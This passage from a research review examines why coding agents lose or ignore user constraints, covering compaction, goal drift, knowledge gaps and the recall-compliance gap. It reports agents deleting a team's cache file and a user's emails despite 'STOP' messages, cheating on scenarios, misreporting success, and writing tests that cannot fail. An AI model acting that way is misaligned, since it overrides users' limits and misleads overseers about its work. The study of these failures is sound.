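Gray Swan's figures are some evidence of whether agents respect a task's purpose, because its definition of cheating covers more than fooling a score. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, which stores files that several teams reuse. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. This freed the space but violated a more important constraint, much as a demo can pass the tests without the library. A model that rarely does this in Gray Swan's scenarios may be less likely to do it elsewhere. Grok 4.7, which cheated in half of its runs, also scored well below Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode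 2.0, but a more capable model might do better on both measures for unrelated reasons.

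## Do agents lose constraints as tasks grow longer and more detailed?

Agents break more requirements in long and detailed tasks, for several reasons that people often lump together as forgetting. Suppose a user asks for a new feature and adds "don't change the database tables". The agent may neglect this instruction because it has so many others to follow. It may give the instruction less weight after reading hundreds of files and test results, even though the instruction is still in its context. Or the model may no longer receive the instruction because the harness has replaced the early conversation with a summary that leaves it out. The evidence is clearest for this last cause.

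### More requirements at once

Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, had agents build the same web service under increasingly detailed instructions. The service runs a blogging site and offers 19 operations on articles, comments, users, profiles and tags. The description of these operations never changed, and neither did the 291 assertions that tested the finished service from outside. Only the requirements on how to build it changed:

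- **Level 0** named a web framework, the library that handles web requests.
- **Level 1** added either a particular database or a division of the code into four layers.
- **Level 2** combined a database with either the four layers or an ORM, a library that lets a program treat database rows as ordinary objects.
- **Level 3** required the database, the layers and the ORM.

With eight frameworks, this made 80 tasks. These are the average shares of assertions passed for five of the ten combinations of model and harness:

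| Model and harness | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.4% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2, Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, OpenHands | 65.8% | 63.2% | 56.7% | 52.2% |

Eight combinations passed more than half of the assertions at level 0, and these lost an average of 30 percentage points by level 3.

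Agents mostly obeyed the structural requirements, although the name "constraint decay" suggests otherwise. Only 1% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's 194 failed runs with Mini-SWE-Agent failed for breaking one. Runs that broke a requirement scored zero, but without that rule the average loss would still have been 28 points. The agents got worse at building a service that worked. About 71% of the failures were logic errors, in which the server started but behaved wrongly. Database code was the leading source of these errors. Wrong queries caused 25.5% of them, and crashes in the database or ORM code caused another 21.2%.

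Requiring the PostgreSQL database lowered scores by 19 points on average, compared with 9 for the layers and less than 2 for an ORM. Agents at level 0 could keep all their data in memory, so requiring a database also meant more code to get wrong. Agents passed about half of the assertions with Express, Koa and Flask, but only about a quarter with Django and FastAPI, which rely more on unstated conventions. The study is therefore good evidence that structural requirements make a task harder, but only weak evidence that agents drop them.

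In a simpler experiment, models dropped the requirements themselves. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) put one to five formatting rules in a prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini followed a single rule every time, but followed all five in only 55% of cases, and in 32.5% when it also had to solve three arithmetic problems. A model that always follows one rule should nearly always follow five, unless the rules interfere with each other. Llama 3.3 followed all five in 95% of cases without the arithmetic and 75% with it. Mittal ran only ten prompts per condition, so the exact rates are uncertain.

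Agents also ignored constraints in business software. For *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) set up an invented company in Odoo, a program for managing a business's orders, stock and staff. The agent had to carry out tasks by writing and running code. In one task, two customers wanted chairs by different dates and within different budgets, and the company required a profit margin of at least 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80% on ten easy tasks. On the hardest tasks, which involved at least five decisions and five constraints, it and GPT-5 often stopped satisfying the constraints.

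Ivanov and colleagues describe four kinds of failure:

- **Lazy code.** Told to order only from American vendors, the agent selected those with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, although the database recorded each vendor's country.
- **Invented facts.** The agent assumed that water-damaged circuit boards must be in a fridge. It found no fridge in the system and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away.
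- **Ignored rules.** A policy required days off to be consecutive, but this rule played no part in the agent's reasoning, and it approved a schedule with scattered days.
- **Overconfidence.** The agent almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was right.

The vendor filter is an example of proxy satisfaction, because the code had a step for selecting American vendors that didn't select them. In the days-off case, the agent seems to have dropped the rule before it started to reason about the schedule. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that the agent was overconfident because Odoo raised an error when the code was malformed, but not when the code broke a company policy. They don't count how often each kind of failure occurred. The harder tasks also required more decisions, so the constraints alone may not explain the decline.

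### More text since the constraint

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Current windows hold from about a hundred thousand to a million tokens, which are words or parts of words. The harness sends the growing record back to the model at every step, so a constraint from the first message stays in the window, followed by more and more text about other things.

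Two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about which constraints weaken. Gamage's *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that prohibitions weakened as a conversation went on, while required phrases persisted. Mittal found that distraction barely affected prohibitions and most affected instructions about the end of an answer.

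Gamage gave 12 models a scripted debugging session. In the second turn, the model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required a phrase, such as an incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as "never use bullet points". After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a full report on the incident, and a program checked it against the rules. Results for individual rules exist for only four models. Here are the shares of reports that obeyed two of the rules:

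| Model | No bullet points, turn 5 | No bullet points, turn 25 | Incident number, turn 5 | Incident number, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 77% | 63% | 37% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The general claim about prohibitions rests mainly on the results for the ban on bullet points. Incident reports usually contain bullet points, so this ban went against a strong habit. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but compliance with the other prohibitions never dropped below 87% in any of the four models.

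Mittal tested single prompts instead of conversations. Each contained a formatting rule and a task, followed by extra work such as a trivia question, an arithmetic problem or an article to summarise. Adding one arithmetic problem lowered compliance with "end with this exact phrase" by 50 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 for each of the other two models. Compliance with a list of forbidden words didn't fall for any of the three models. Mittal's explanation is that a prohibition applies to every word the model writes, while a closing phrase becomes relevant only after hundreds of words about something else. The experiment used only six prompts for each kind of rule, repeating them with different extra tasks.

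Differences in design could explain the disagreement. Gamage's models had to include the required phrases in every reply, so the conversation filled up with examples to copy, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves no examples. Mittal's models had to produce the closing phrase only once, with no earlier example. The results also partly agree. Gamage's rules also required a fixed closing phrase, and Qwen 3.5 left it out of more than half of its reports at every length tested. In both studies, models obeyed most of the prohibitions. Models may therefore be most likely to lose a constraint when it opposes a habit or applies only at the end, whether or not it is a prohibition.

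Both studies used formatting rules because a program can check them exactly. Neither tested a rule like "don't change the database tables". Mittal's three models and most of Gamage's, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, are also old, dating from 2025 or earlier. The four models with results for individual rules are newer, but they were never among the strongest available.

Giving a model accurate information doesn't guarantee that it acts on it. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) had an agent carry out the steps of a project as a user asked for them. The agent had to avoid repeating finished steps or starting blocked ones. Without a reasoning stage before each reply, Qwen3-235B completed 38% of projects without a mistake, and 55% when every message included a correct, up-to-date checklist. In one case the agent noted that the checklist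 marked a step as done and then repeated the step, which resembles the recall-compliance gap.

### Constraints that a summary leaves out

A long task can produce more text than the context window holds. Most harnesses deal with this by compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. When the record of the task fills about 90% to 95% of the window, the harness prompts the model to summarise its work, then replaces the record with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. If the user stated a constraint in conversation and the summary omits it, the constraint stays out of the model's context unless someone repeats it or the agent finds it in a file.

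Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, described such a loss in February 2026. Yue had told OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can run commands on a user's computer, to suggest emails to archive or delete but not to act until told to. According to Yue's posts, which Willison reproduced, this had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the resulting summary omitted the instruction. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* adds that the agent later edited its memory file, whose contents survive compaction.

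Compaction doesn't explain the whole incident. Yue's screenshot shows the agent still deleting emails after messages such as "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW". Yue sent these after the deletions had begun, so the earlier compaction can't have removed them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation 100 times with a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted an email without permission before compaction, but did so in 30 sessions after compaction. It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left out the constraint (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

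The summary can also misdescribe the task. In one session, it changed a request for suggestions into an instruction to delete promotional emails and spam. Such errors may explain why the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions where the user's next message repeated the constraint.

Compaction changes both the length and the contents of the text, so a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate their effects. Chen (2026) tested them separately in *Governance Decay*. Seven models received a company policy, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model broke the policy while it was in view. After compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for two other models. Chen then edited the summaries given to GLM-5.1. The model broke the policy 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never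 when it was put back into the same summary. GLM-5.1 also never broke the policy when given the full conversation, although at 5,900 tokens this was short for an agent.

The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke company policies in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which made them more likely to lose the policy. When the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that preserved the policy fell from 88% to 23%.

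### What coding agents keep and lose

In coding tasks, summaries tend to keep the description of what to build but lose the rules for how to build it. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules, which prohibited copying the original, using the internet, and wrapping the original instead of writing a new program. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth about two, even though the harness had instructed the model to preserve the user's constraints. Each summary drew on the previous one, so an omitted rule rarely returned. The average number of omitted rules varied widely by model, from 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex to 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

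These losses hardly affected the scores. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted their work often or rarely. An agent can reread its code to see what it has built, but the code doesn't record an instruction to stay off the internet. Benchmark scores mostly measure the finished program, so they can stay high while the agent loses rules that matter to the user.

Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions, where users stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary dropped 6% of the constraints that described a feature, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Language models identified the constraints and judged whether the summary kept them. The overall loss was 19% according to the first judge and 24.5% according to a second. The study didn't measure whether agents then broke the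 lost constraints. In the program-rebuilding task, the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't have caused it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues found much heavier losses. Their summaries kept only 17% of the constraints inserted into long conversations. In coding-agent records where the constraint came from the original bug report, no method kept more than 28.6%. These figures probably overstate the problem for current coding agents, because most of the summaries came from small, openly available models and some methods didn't use a language model to write a summary. Length also made a large difference. In one set of agent conversations, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell steadily as the conversations approached 100,000 tokens. Both studies found that instructions about how to work were among the most likely to disappear.

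### Goal drift

Researchers call an agent's gradual departure from the objective in its instructions "goal drift". It can happen even when the instructions remain in the agent's context. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three small models 12 programming requests in a row. The harness added a file to the system prompt with a constraint, such as reusing an earlier login check to save time. In some runs, the code included comments with reasons to break the constraint, such as security. GPT-5 mini followed the time-saving constraint at first, but by the ninth request was breaking it in every run with such comments. The other two models rarely broke it.

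This looks more like persuasion than forgetting. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up constraints that made the code less secure but rarely gave up ones that protected security, even when comments argued against those too. Without comments, two models still violated one rule more often over time, but these violations may have been ordinary mistakes, because a second check found no sign that the models intended them. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) also reports that pressure from text in the context can make many agents drift from their goals.

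A fuller context window does not reliably cause drift. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, discusses a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had runs that collapsed and rarely recovered, but the collapses had no clear connection to how full the window was.

Newer agents keep to the main goal well. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built browser games in runs of around a thousand model calls, with several compactions. Between 96% and 100% of their work served the requested game, and at least 94% did on the largest tasks. One model's focus dipped on those tasks, but in the first quarter of the run rather than the last. GPT-6.1 Sol departed from its initial plan in about 9% of its work near the end, but nearly all of this work still served the game.

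This agrees with the finding that summaries usually preserve what to build. But a measure of whether work serves the main goal can miss a broken side constraint. An agent that has lost the instruction "don't change the database tables" could change them to make the requested feature work, and the change would still count as work towards the goal.

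## Do agents fail because they do not know the techniques?

Forgetting the instruction can't explain most of Luu's results. Nearly all the agents told to use QuickCheck or TLA+ did so but got little out of it, perhaps because they didn't know how to use the tool well.

### What the knowledge hypothesis predicts

The knowledge hypothesis is that an agent uses a technique superficially because the model hasn't learned to use it well. But "knowing a technique" can mean several things. For a Zstandard decoder, it could mean any of these:

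| | Fuzzing | Verus |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what the technique is | Run the program on many generated inputs | Prove that code meets a specification |
| Knowing how to apply it to this program | Build valid frames with random contents and check the output | Write contracts for the decoder's own functions, and the loop invariants needed to prove them |
| Choosing where to aim it | Entropy coding, or blocks with at least 32,768 sequences | The formula for the number of sequences |

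Luu's agents knew what the techniques were, since they wrote fuzzers that ran and proofs that Verus accepted. A lack of knowledge can plausibly explain their failure only if it means that they couldn't apply the techniques to this program or didn't know where to use them.

If agents fail because they do not know the techniques, they should use rare tools worse than common ones, because the training data contains fewer good examples of rare tools. They should also fail even when the user states the purpose. For example, telling an agent that most inputs must reach the decoding code won't help if the agent can't build a valid frame. Documentation or training on good examples should help much more than a reminder of the goal.

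### Reasons to think agents lack the knowledge

Programmers have published far less code in Verus, TLA+ or Lean than in Python or ordinary Rust, and much of the public Lean code is mathematics. Property-based testing is also less popular than testing with fixed examples. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe et al., 2025) attributes this to the difficulty of finding meaningful properties.

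Ordinary tests are plentiful, but many are poor. In the projects that Pasternak and colleagues studied, human-written tests missed more than a third of the small faults inserted into the code. A model trained on such tests could learn to write ones that look right but catch few faults.

Older models lacked the necessary skill. Maaz and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vikram and colleagues that had models write property-based tests from the documentation of 40 Python functions. With the best model and prompt, only 41% of the tests ran without error and passed on the existing code, and the tests captured at most 21% of the documented properties.

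*The proof is in the spec* (2026), by Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, discusses SysMoBench, a benchmark in which models describe real systems in the specification language TLA+. When the system was Etcd, a database that uses a method called Raft to keep copies of its data in agreement, Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which had little to do with Etcd's code. Across the leading models, specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the code. The models could write TLA+ but often failed to apply it to the program they were given. However, a model that could have described Etcd but reproduced a familiar example instead would have produced the same result.

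Jamie Brandon's agents said they were writing snapshot tests, then wrote unit tests. It is harder to believe that these agents didn't know the difference, because snapshot tests are simple and common.

Luu's scores don't fit the prediction about rare tools well. Agents did no better with Rust's built-in test framework, the most familiar tool in the experiment, than with the plain request. They scored higher with ACL2, which few programmers have used, although Luu excluded many of the ACL2 runs. The scores are too noisy to rule out an effect of rarity.

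Luu's language comparison shows a clear knowledge gap in Clojure, where nearly all the medium-effort decoders failed because they misused the same function. The fuzzing results were less uniform. A few agents generated structured inputs even though they had the same model and instruction as the rest, so the model had at least some of the relevant knowledge, even if most runs didn't use it. Agents also often named the risky parts of the format correctly, so many of them knew which parts to test.

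The agents told to use Hegel read its manual and still wrote only a few simple properties. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because such manuals mostly explain which functions to call. A tutorial-style skill on choosing properties and inputs would test it better.

### Finding bugs in 100 Python packages

Maaz and colleagues got much better results from property-based testing in 2025, with a much older model than Luu's. Their agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it a long prompt with six steps:

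1. Work out whether the target is a file, a module or a single function.
2. Read the code and its documentation.
3. Propose properties that the code claims to have, supported by its documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it.
4. Test the most promising properties with Hypothesis, using inputs that the code is meant to accept.
5. Run the tests. If a test fails, decide whether the bug is real. If it passes, check that the test is meaningful.
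6. Report any genuine bug, with a short script that reproduces it.

When a test passes, the prompt tells the agent to check whether the inputs were trivial and whether the test only covered a wrapper that doesn't contain the real logic. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz and colleagues describe a run in which this instruction helped. A test had passed, but the agent noticed that it had put the whole test inside code that caught errors. Without that code, the test failed and exposed a bug.

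The check isn't fully reliable. One of the agent's published bug reports, on the date library python-dateutil, includes a test that can never fail because it catches and ignores every failed assertion, so the agent must have confirmed the problem in some other way.

The researchers ran the agent on 933 modules from 100 packages. They chose 30 of the packages by hand and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. Each module took about nine minutes and cost $5.87 on average. The agent chose which functions and properties to test and produced 984 bug reports.

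Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of these reports. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting, with margins of error of about 14 and 13 percentage points. They often disagreed at first, scoring 0.31 on an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 50 reports came from the 80% that the model scored highest, so the valid share of all 984 is probably lower. If the bottom 20% contained no valid bugs, a 56% rate in the rest would still mean about 440 valid bugs. A stricter scoring method picked out 21 reports, of which 18 were valid.

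One bug was in a function that splits a dictionary (a set of labelled values) into smaller pieces. The agent tested the property that rejoining the pieces gives the original dictionary. Asked to split five entries, a to e, into pieces of two, the function returned a and b three times. This is a good property to test because correct and incorrect functions give different results on almost any input that needs more than one piece. Luu's agents rarely found such properties for the error-prone parts of Zstandard.

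The researchers reported five bugs to the packages' maintainers, who merged fixes for three. The python-dateutil report was mistaken. The agent assumed that Easter must fall on a Sunday, but the function returned a date in the old Julian calendar, and Python calculates weekdays using the modern one.

These results suggest that models can apply property-based testing and aim it well. But unlike Luu's agents, this agent was testing code that other people had already written and documented, which made its job easier in one respect. The prompt recommends round-trip properties, in which decoding an encoded value must return the original. To use one, Luu's agents would have had to write a Zstandard encoder as well as the decoder. If an agent got the bit order wrong in both, the mistakes would cancel out and the test would pass.

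More recently, *Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) describes a property-based testing library that the software company Datadog built for coding agents and used to find 535 previously unknown bugs in 26 systems. Anthropic says that 90.6% of 1,752 assessed security reports from Claude Mythos Preview were valid. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 56%, because it covers only reports that the model had rated high or critical, and the work wasn't specifically property-based testing.

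Choosing an aim also includes judging which bugs matter. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (2026), Keles describes filing more than 500 bug reports in a month, then wondering whether cases that billions of people had never hit were important. Keles explains that testers are outsiders who understand a system less well than its maintainers do. This difference in understanding also partly accounts for the gap between the 56% and the 32% in the 2025 study.

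### Who chose the properties in the proofs for 123 libraries?

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a theorem prover at least as unfamiliar to most programmers as Lean.

The properties came from existing fuzz tests. All 123 libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, where each test passes generated inputs to one entry point of a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic turned the expected outcome of each test into a property of the compiled program. For every input under 64 MB, the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed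 assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them against those properties.

People had therefore chosen the entry points and written any assertions, and Anthropic had defined what counted as success. Claude had to work out the proofs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat.

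This is strong evidence that a current model can apply a rare tool to real programs, but not that it would choose useful properties. The properties are also narrow, since they require correct output only if the original fuzz test checked for it. For some targets, Anthropic published specifications that Claude couldn't prove.

Two side projects come closer to Luu's task. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib implementation conforms to the format's public description. Anthropic's researchers also had a model write an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and use Verus to prove that it behaves like CPython, the standard version of Python. Luu's Verus agents also had a public description to work from, but they never applied Verus to their decoders. Those agents ran on a different company's model, which may have less knowledge of Verus. The assignments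 also differed, since Luu's agents had to deliver a decoder, whereas the proofs themselves were the assignment in the side projects.

Work in Lean shows a similar contrast. Anthropic had a team of agents prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which took a little under two weeks. A separate program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, so the agents couldn't have proved an easier statement instead. Verifying software requires different skills, but if a model that can write such a proof writes trivial proofs about arithmetic, the reason is unlikely to be that it doesn't know Lean.

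Earlier agents seem to have had trouble directing a project even when they could do many of its steps. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written by a formal methods expert, reports that Claude Code could complete many complex Lean steps by itself but needed a human "project manager" for the whole formalization.

### Fuzzing against a fixed target

Agents also do well at fuzzing when someone else has defined what a correct result is. In *Formalizing CPython* (2026), Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from CPython into Lean line by line. Before trying to prove anything about a copy, they compared it with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. A second agent then reviewed the work. By November, 4,071 functions had passed review, and the project had produced 418 bug reports about Python itself. About 55 of these describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the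 interpreter or corrupt memory.

The comparison is a form of differential testing in which the copy has to do whatever real Python does. Unlike in Luu's runs, other people had written one of the two versions, so the agent couldn't put the same bug in both. The comparison also checked each model against the real program.

Anthropic's researchers tested their Python interpreter similarly, according to OpenNET, by running more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both it and CPython. The results matched in 99.95% of cases. The other 0.05%, about 850 programs, were known edge cases. Trail of Bits' zlib fuzzing lab also had a fixed target, since the company told the model which class of bug to look for.

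### Does a workflow supply knowledge or purpose?

A detailed workflow can teach an agent how to use a technique while also reminding it what the technique is for. The prompt that Maaz and colleagues used did both:

| Part of the prompt | Knowledge it supplies | How it keeps the purpose in view |
|---|---|---|
| Short reference to Hypothesis | How to generate inputs | |
| Examples of useful properties | What to test for | |
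| Instruction to read the code that calls a function | How to find out which inputs are valid | |
| To-do list | | Makes it harder to skip a step |
| Check on passing tests | What makes a test trivial | Makes the agent ask whether a test could find a bug |
| Reminder that one real bug is worth more than 100 passing tests | | Repeats the goal |

Maaz and colleagues tested only the complete prompt, so the agent's success doesn't show which part it needed. The reference and examples could have supplied knowledge it lacked, or the to-do list and reminders could have helped it keep sight of the goal. Comparing this study with Luu's doesn't show which explanation is right, because Luu's instruction "Use QuickCheck" provided neither kind of help.

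When a short prompt gets good results, the prompt is less likely to have supplied the knowledge the model needed. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case reported by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. Cherny had Opus 5.5 formalize the code of a toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes TLA+, and got 16 proposed fixes from a couple of short prompts. A few sentences can't teach a model Lean, so it must already have known enough. This is a single success, and it doesn't show how often the same approach fails.

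Agents may not need elaborate workflows to find bugs in general. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, which rarely cause the crashes that automated tools detect. The simplest methods worked best. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 severe flaws in open-source libraries "with little to no prompting". But an agent can find a bug by reading the code, so these results don't show that it could have built a good fuzzer.

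In all of these projects, whether the prompts were long or short, the task itself was to find bugs or prove a property, so an agent that found nothing had little to show for its work. Luu's agents instead had to deliver a working decoder, so a fuzzer that found no bugs looked to them like a sign that the decoder was ready.

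## Do agents fail because a goal they know stops guiding their choices?

A model may test less carefully when testing is one step in a larger job. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this effect in a much simpler skill, estimating the heights of blocks. Models consistently spent less time on the estimates when these were part of a larger task than when they were the whole task. This would have been reasonable if the models had still arranged the blocks as well as possible, but most didn't. The models date from early 2025 or before, but the result shows that an agent can have a skill without fully using it.

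The goal-salience hypothesis applies this idea to testing and verification. Under this hypothesis, the agent knows the purpose of a technique or constraint, but this knowledge influences its choices too little.

The hypothesis has two forms, the recall-compliance gap and specification satisficing. Both differ from forgetting, and an observer can partly tell the three apart by questioning the agent and reading its reasoning:

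| Explanation | Can the agent state the constraint when asked? | What its reasoning contains |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | No | No mention of the constraint |
| Recall-compliance gap | Yes | No mention, or a mention that changes nothing |
| Specification satisficing | Yes | A reason why a choice that violates it is acceptable |

### Restating a rule and obeying it

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tests for the recall-compliance gap with a benchmark called StateTrack-Bench. Each conversation starts with a lasting rule, such as never recommending a product that costs more than $50. Several turns on related topics follow without repeating the rule. The benchmark then forks the conversation into two copies. In one, the user asks an ordinary question whose answer should obey the rule. In the other, the user asks the model to list the rules it has been given. Because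 the copies are separate, the request to list the rules can't remind the model to obey them.

Seven models gave 875 answers, of which 79 failed. In 70 of those (88.6%), the model restated the rule correctly in the other copy. In one example, GPT-5.4 recommended $349 headphones despite the $50 limit. Repeating the rule after a failure fully restored compliance in 53% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 67% to 100% for the other models that had failed. In most of these cases the reminder added no new information, so it probably helped by making the rule more prominent, although a second attempt alone might have helped.

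The effect was small for most models. Six of the seven succeeded in at least 90% of their answers, and one never failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in only 62.4% and accounted for 47 of the 79 failures. The other six still restated the rule in 27 of their 32 failures. The average success rate barely changed as conversations got longer, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. In a longer test without Gemini, compliance was 94.4% at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50. The models restated the rule correctly in all seven violations at turn 50, but in five of them the model miscounted something it had to count in its own answer. Those five look like an inability to follow the rule, since the model may have been trying to obey.

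It is also unclear how many of the 79 failures involved a broken rule, because an answer that obeyed the rule still failed if it handled the user's question badly. In a smaller check of 70 answers, Zhu and Yuan scored obeying the rule and handling the question separately. Thirty answers failed, and 17 of them had obeyed the rule. Of the 13 that broke it, only 3 came with a correct restatement.

The other 10 came from Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which seldom restated the rules in this check. Gemini never did so in ten attempts, although the main results list a correct restatement in 43 of its 47 failures. Claude sometimes obeyed a rule and then refused to state it, so a failed restatement doesn't prove that a model has forgotten the rule. The scores for GPT-5.4-mini also conflict, with 98.4% overall but an average of 89.0% across the five kinds of rule. The 88.6% is therefore good evidence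 that the gap exists, but it doesn't reliably show how much the gap contributes to failures. The tasks were also conversations that didn't involve writing code or running tools.

A second experiment shows the gap more clearly in one model. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) gave Gemma 4 31B a system prompt telling it to answer only in English, then had the user ask for an answer in French later in the conversation. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange came before the request, and never when eight did. Yet when asked to check the conversation for conflicting instructions, or a finished answer for violations, it was right nearly every time. Conversation length mattered much more here than in StateTrack-Bench, perhaps because the user's latest message asked for the exact opposite of the rule.

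Kariyappa and Suh also used a language model to examine the written reasoning behind failed answers from three models. Some of the reasoning left out the rule, and some included it but gave priority to the wrong instruction. With formatting rules, omitting the rule became more common for two of the models as the conversation grew. A model can therefore detect a violation when asked and still leave the rule out of its reasoning when it answers.

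Sometimes the model reasoned correctly but still broke the rule in its answer. In one case, the system prompt prohibited revealing the code word "noragrets". When the user asked for a description of the system prompt in pseudocode, the model noted in its reasoning that the answer must not contain the word, then included it.

### Coding agents that can name the bug they just wrote

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, similarly gave coding agents two versions of each task. They took 20 places in real C and C++ projects that had once contained a memory-safety bug, such as a missing check on the length of some data. They removed the surrounding code and asked agents to rewrite it from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other.

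All five agents wrote working, secure code less often in the second version, with an average drop of 35.4 percentage points. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in Luu's experiment, fell from 91% to 42%. Adding one sentence that asked for good security practices raised it to 68%, so the model knew more about memory safety than it had first applied.

Whenever one of three agents reproduced the original bug, the researchers continued its conversation in two copies. In one, they asked whether the code contained any bugs, and the agents named the exact bug in 69.9% of cases. In the other, they asked why the agent had written the code that way, and in 76.5% of cases it answered that it had followed similar code elsewhere in the project, which had a similar vulnerability. The agents seldom mentioned the bug unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in 11.8% of its closing messages, and GPT-6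 Astra never did.

These agents may not have known about the bug while writing the code. A direct question about bugs makes an agent look for them, and it may find one it never considered. It may also make up a plausible explanation afterwards. Sun and colleagues asked these questions only about code with the bug, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the 69.9%. In *BOBA*, agents that reviewed finished code did little better than guessing, but they were judging whether a new feature worked, and memory-safety bugs are much more familiar mistakes.

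Luu's palindrome case resembles the recall-compliance gap, because the agent named the risk and then chose an input that couldn't reveal it. The same explanation remains a guess for the random-bytes fuzzers, because nobody has forked a fuzzing run to ask the agent what inputs a good fuzzer for Zstandard would need.

*MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents, gives a rough idea of how common such failures are. In 30.6% of failed attempts, the agent reached the right final state and gave a correct reply but violated an instruction. This share partly reflects the benchmark's design, because people added instructions to some tasks until a reference model failed.

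Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, gave coding agents 358 tasks with about eight constraints each, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of ten models, met 70.1% of the individual constraints. A language model then assigned a cause to each of 20,726 failures by other models:

| Assigned cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent didn't perceive the constraint | 38.2% |
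| It gave the constraint low priority | 21.9% |
| It complied only in part | 14.5% |
| It misunderstood the constraint | 13.3% |
| The harness interfered | 6.9% |
| The agent lacked the ability | 5.2% |

Inability is the least common cause, as the goal-salience hypothesis would predict. But the labelling model inferred the causes from each constraint's text and another model's reasons for marking it as failed. Nobody asked the agents to restate the constraints, so the largest category could include constraints that an agent overlooked, forgot, or knew but never mentioned.

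### Looking for the constraint inside the model

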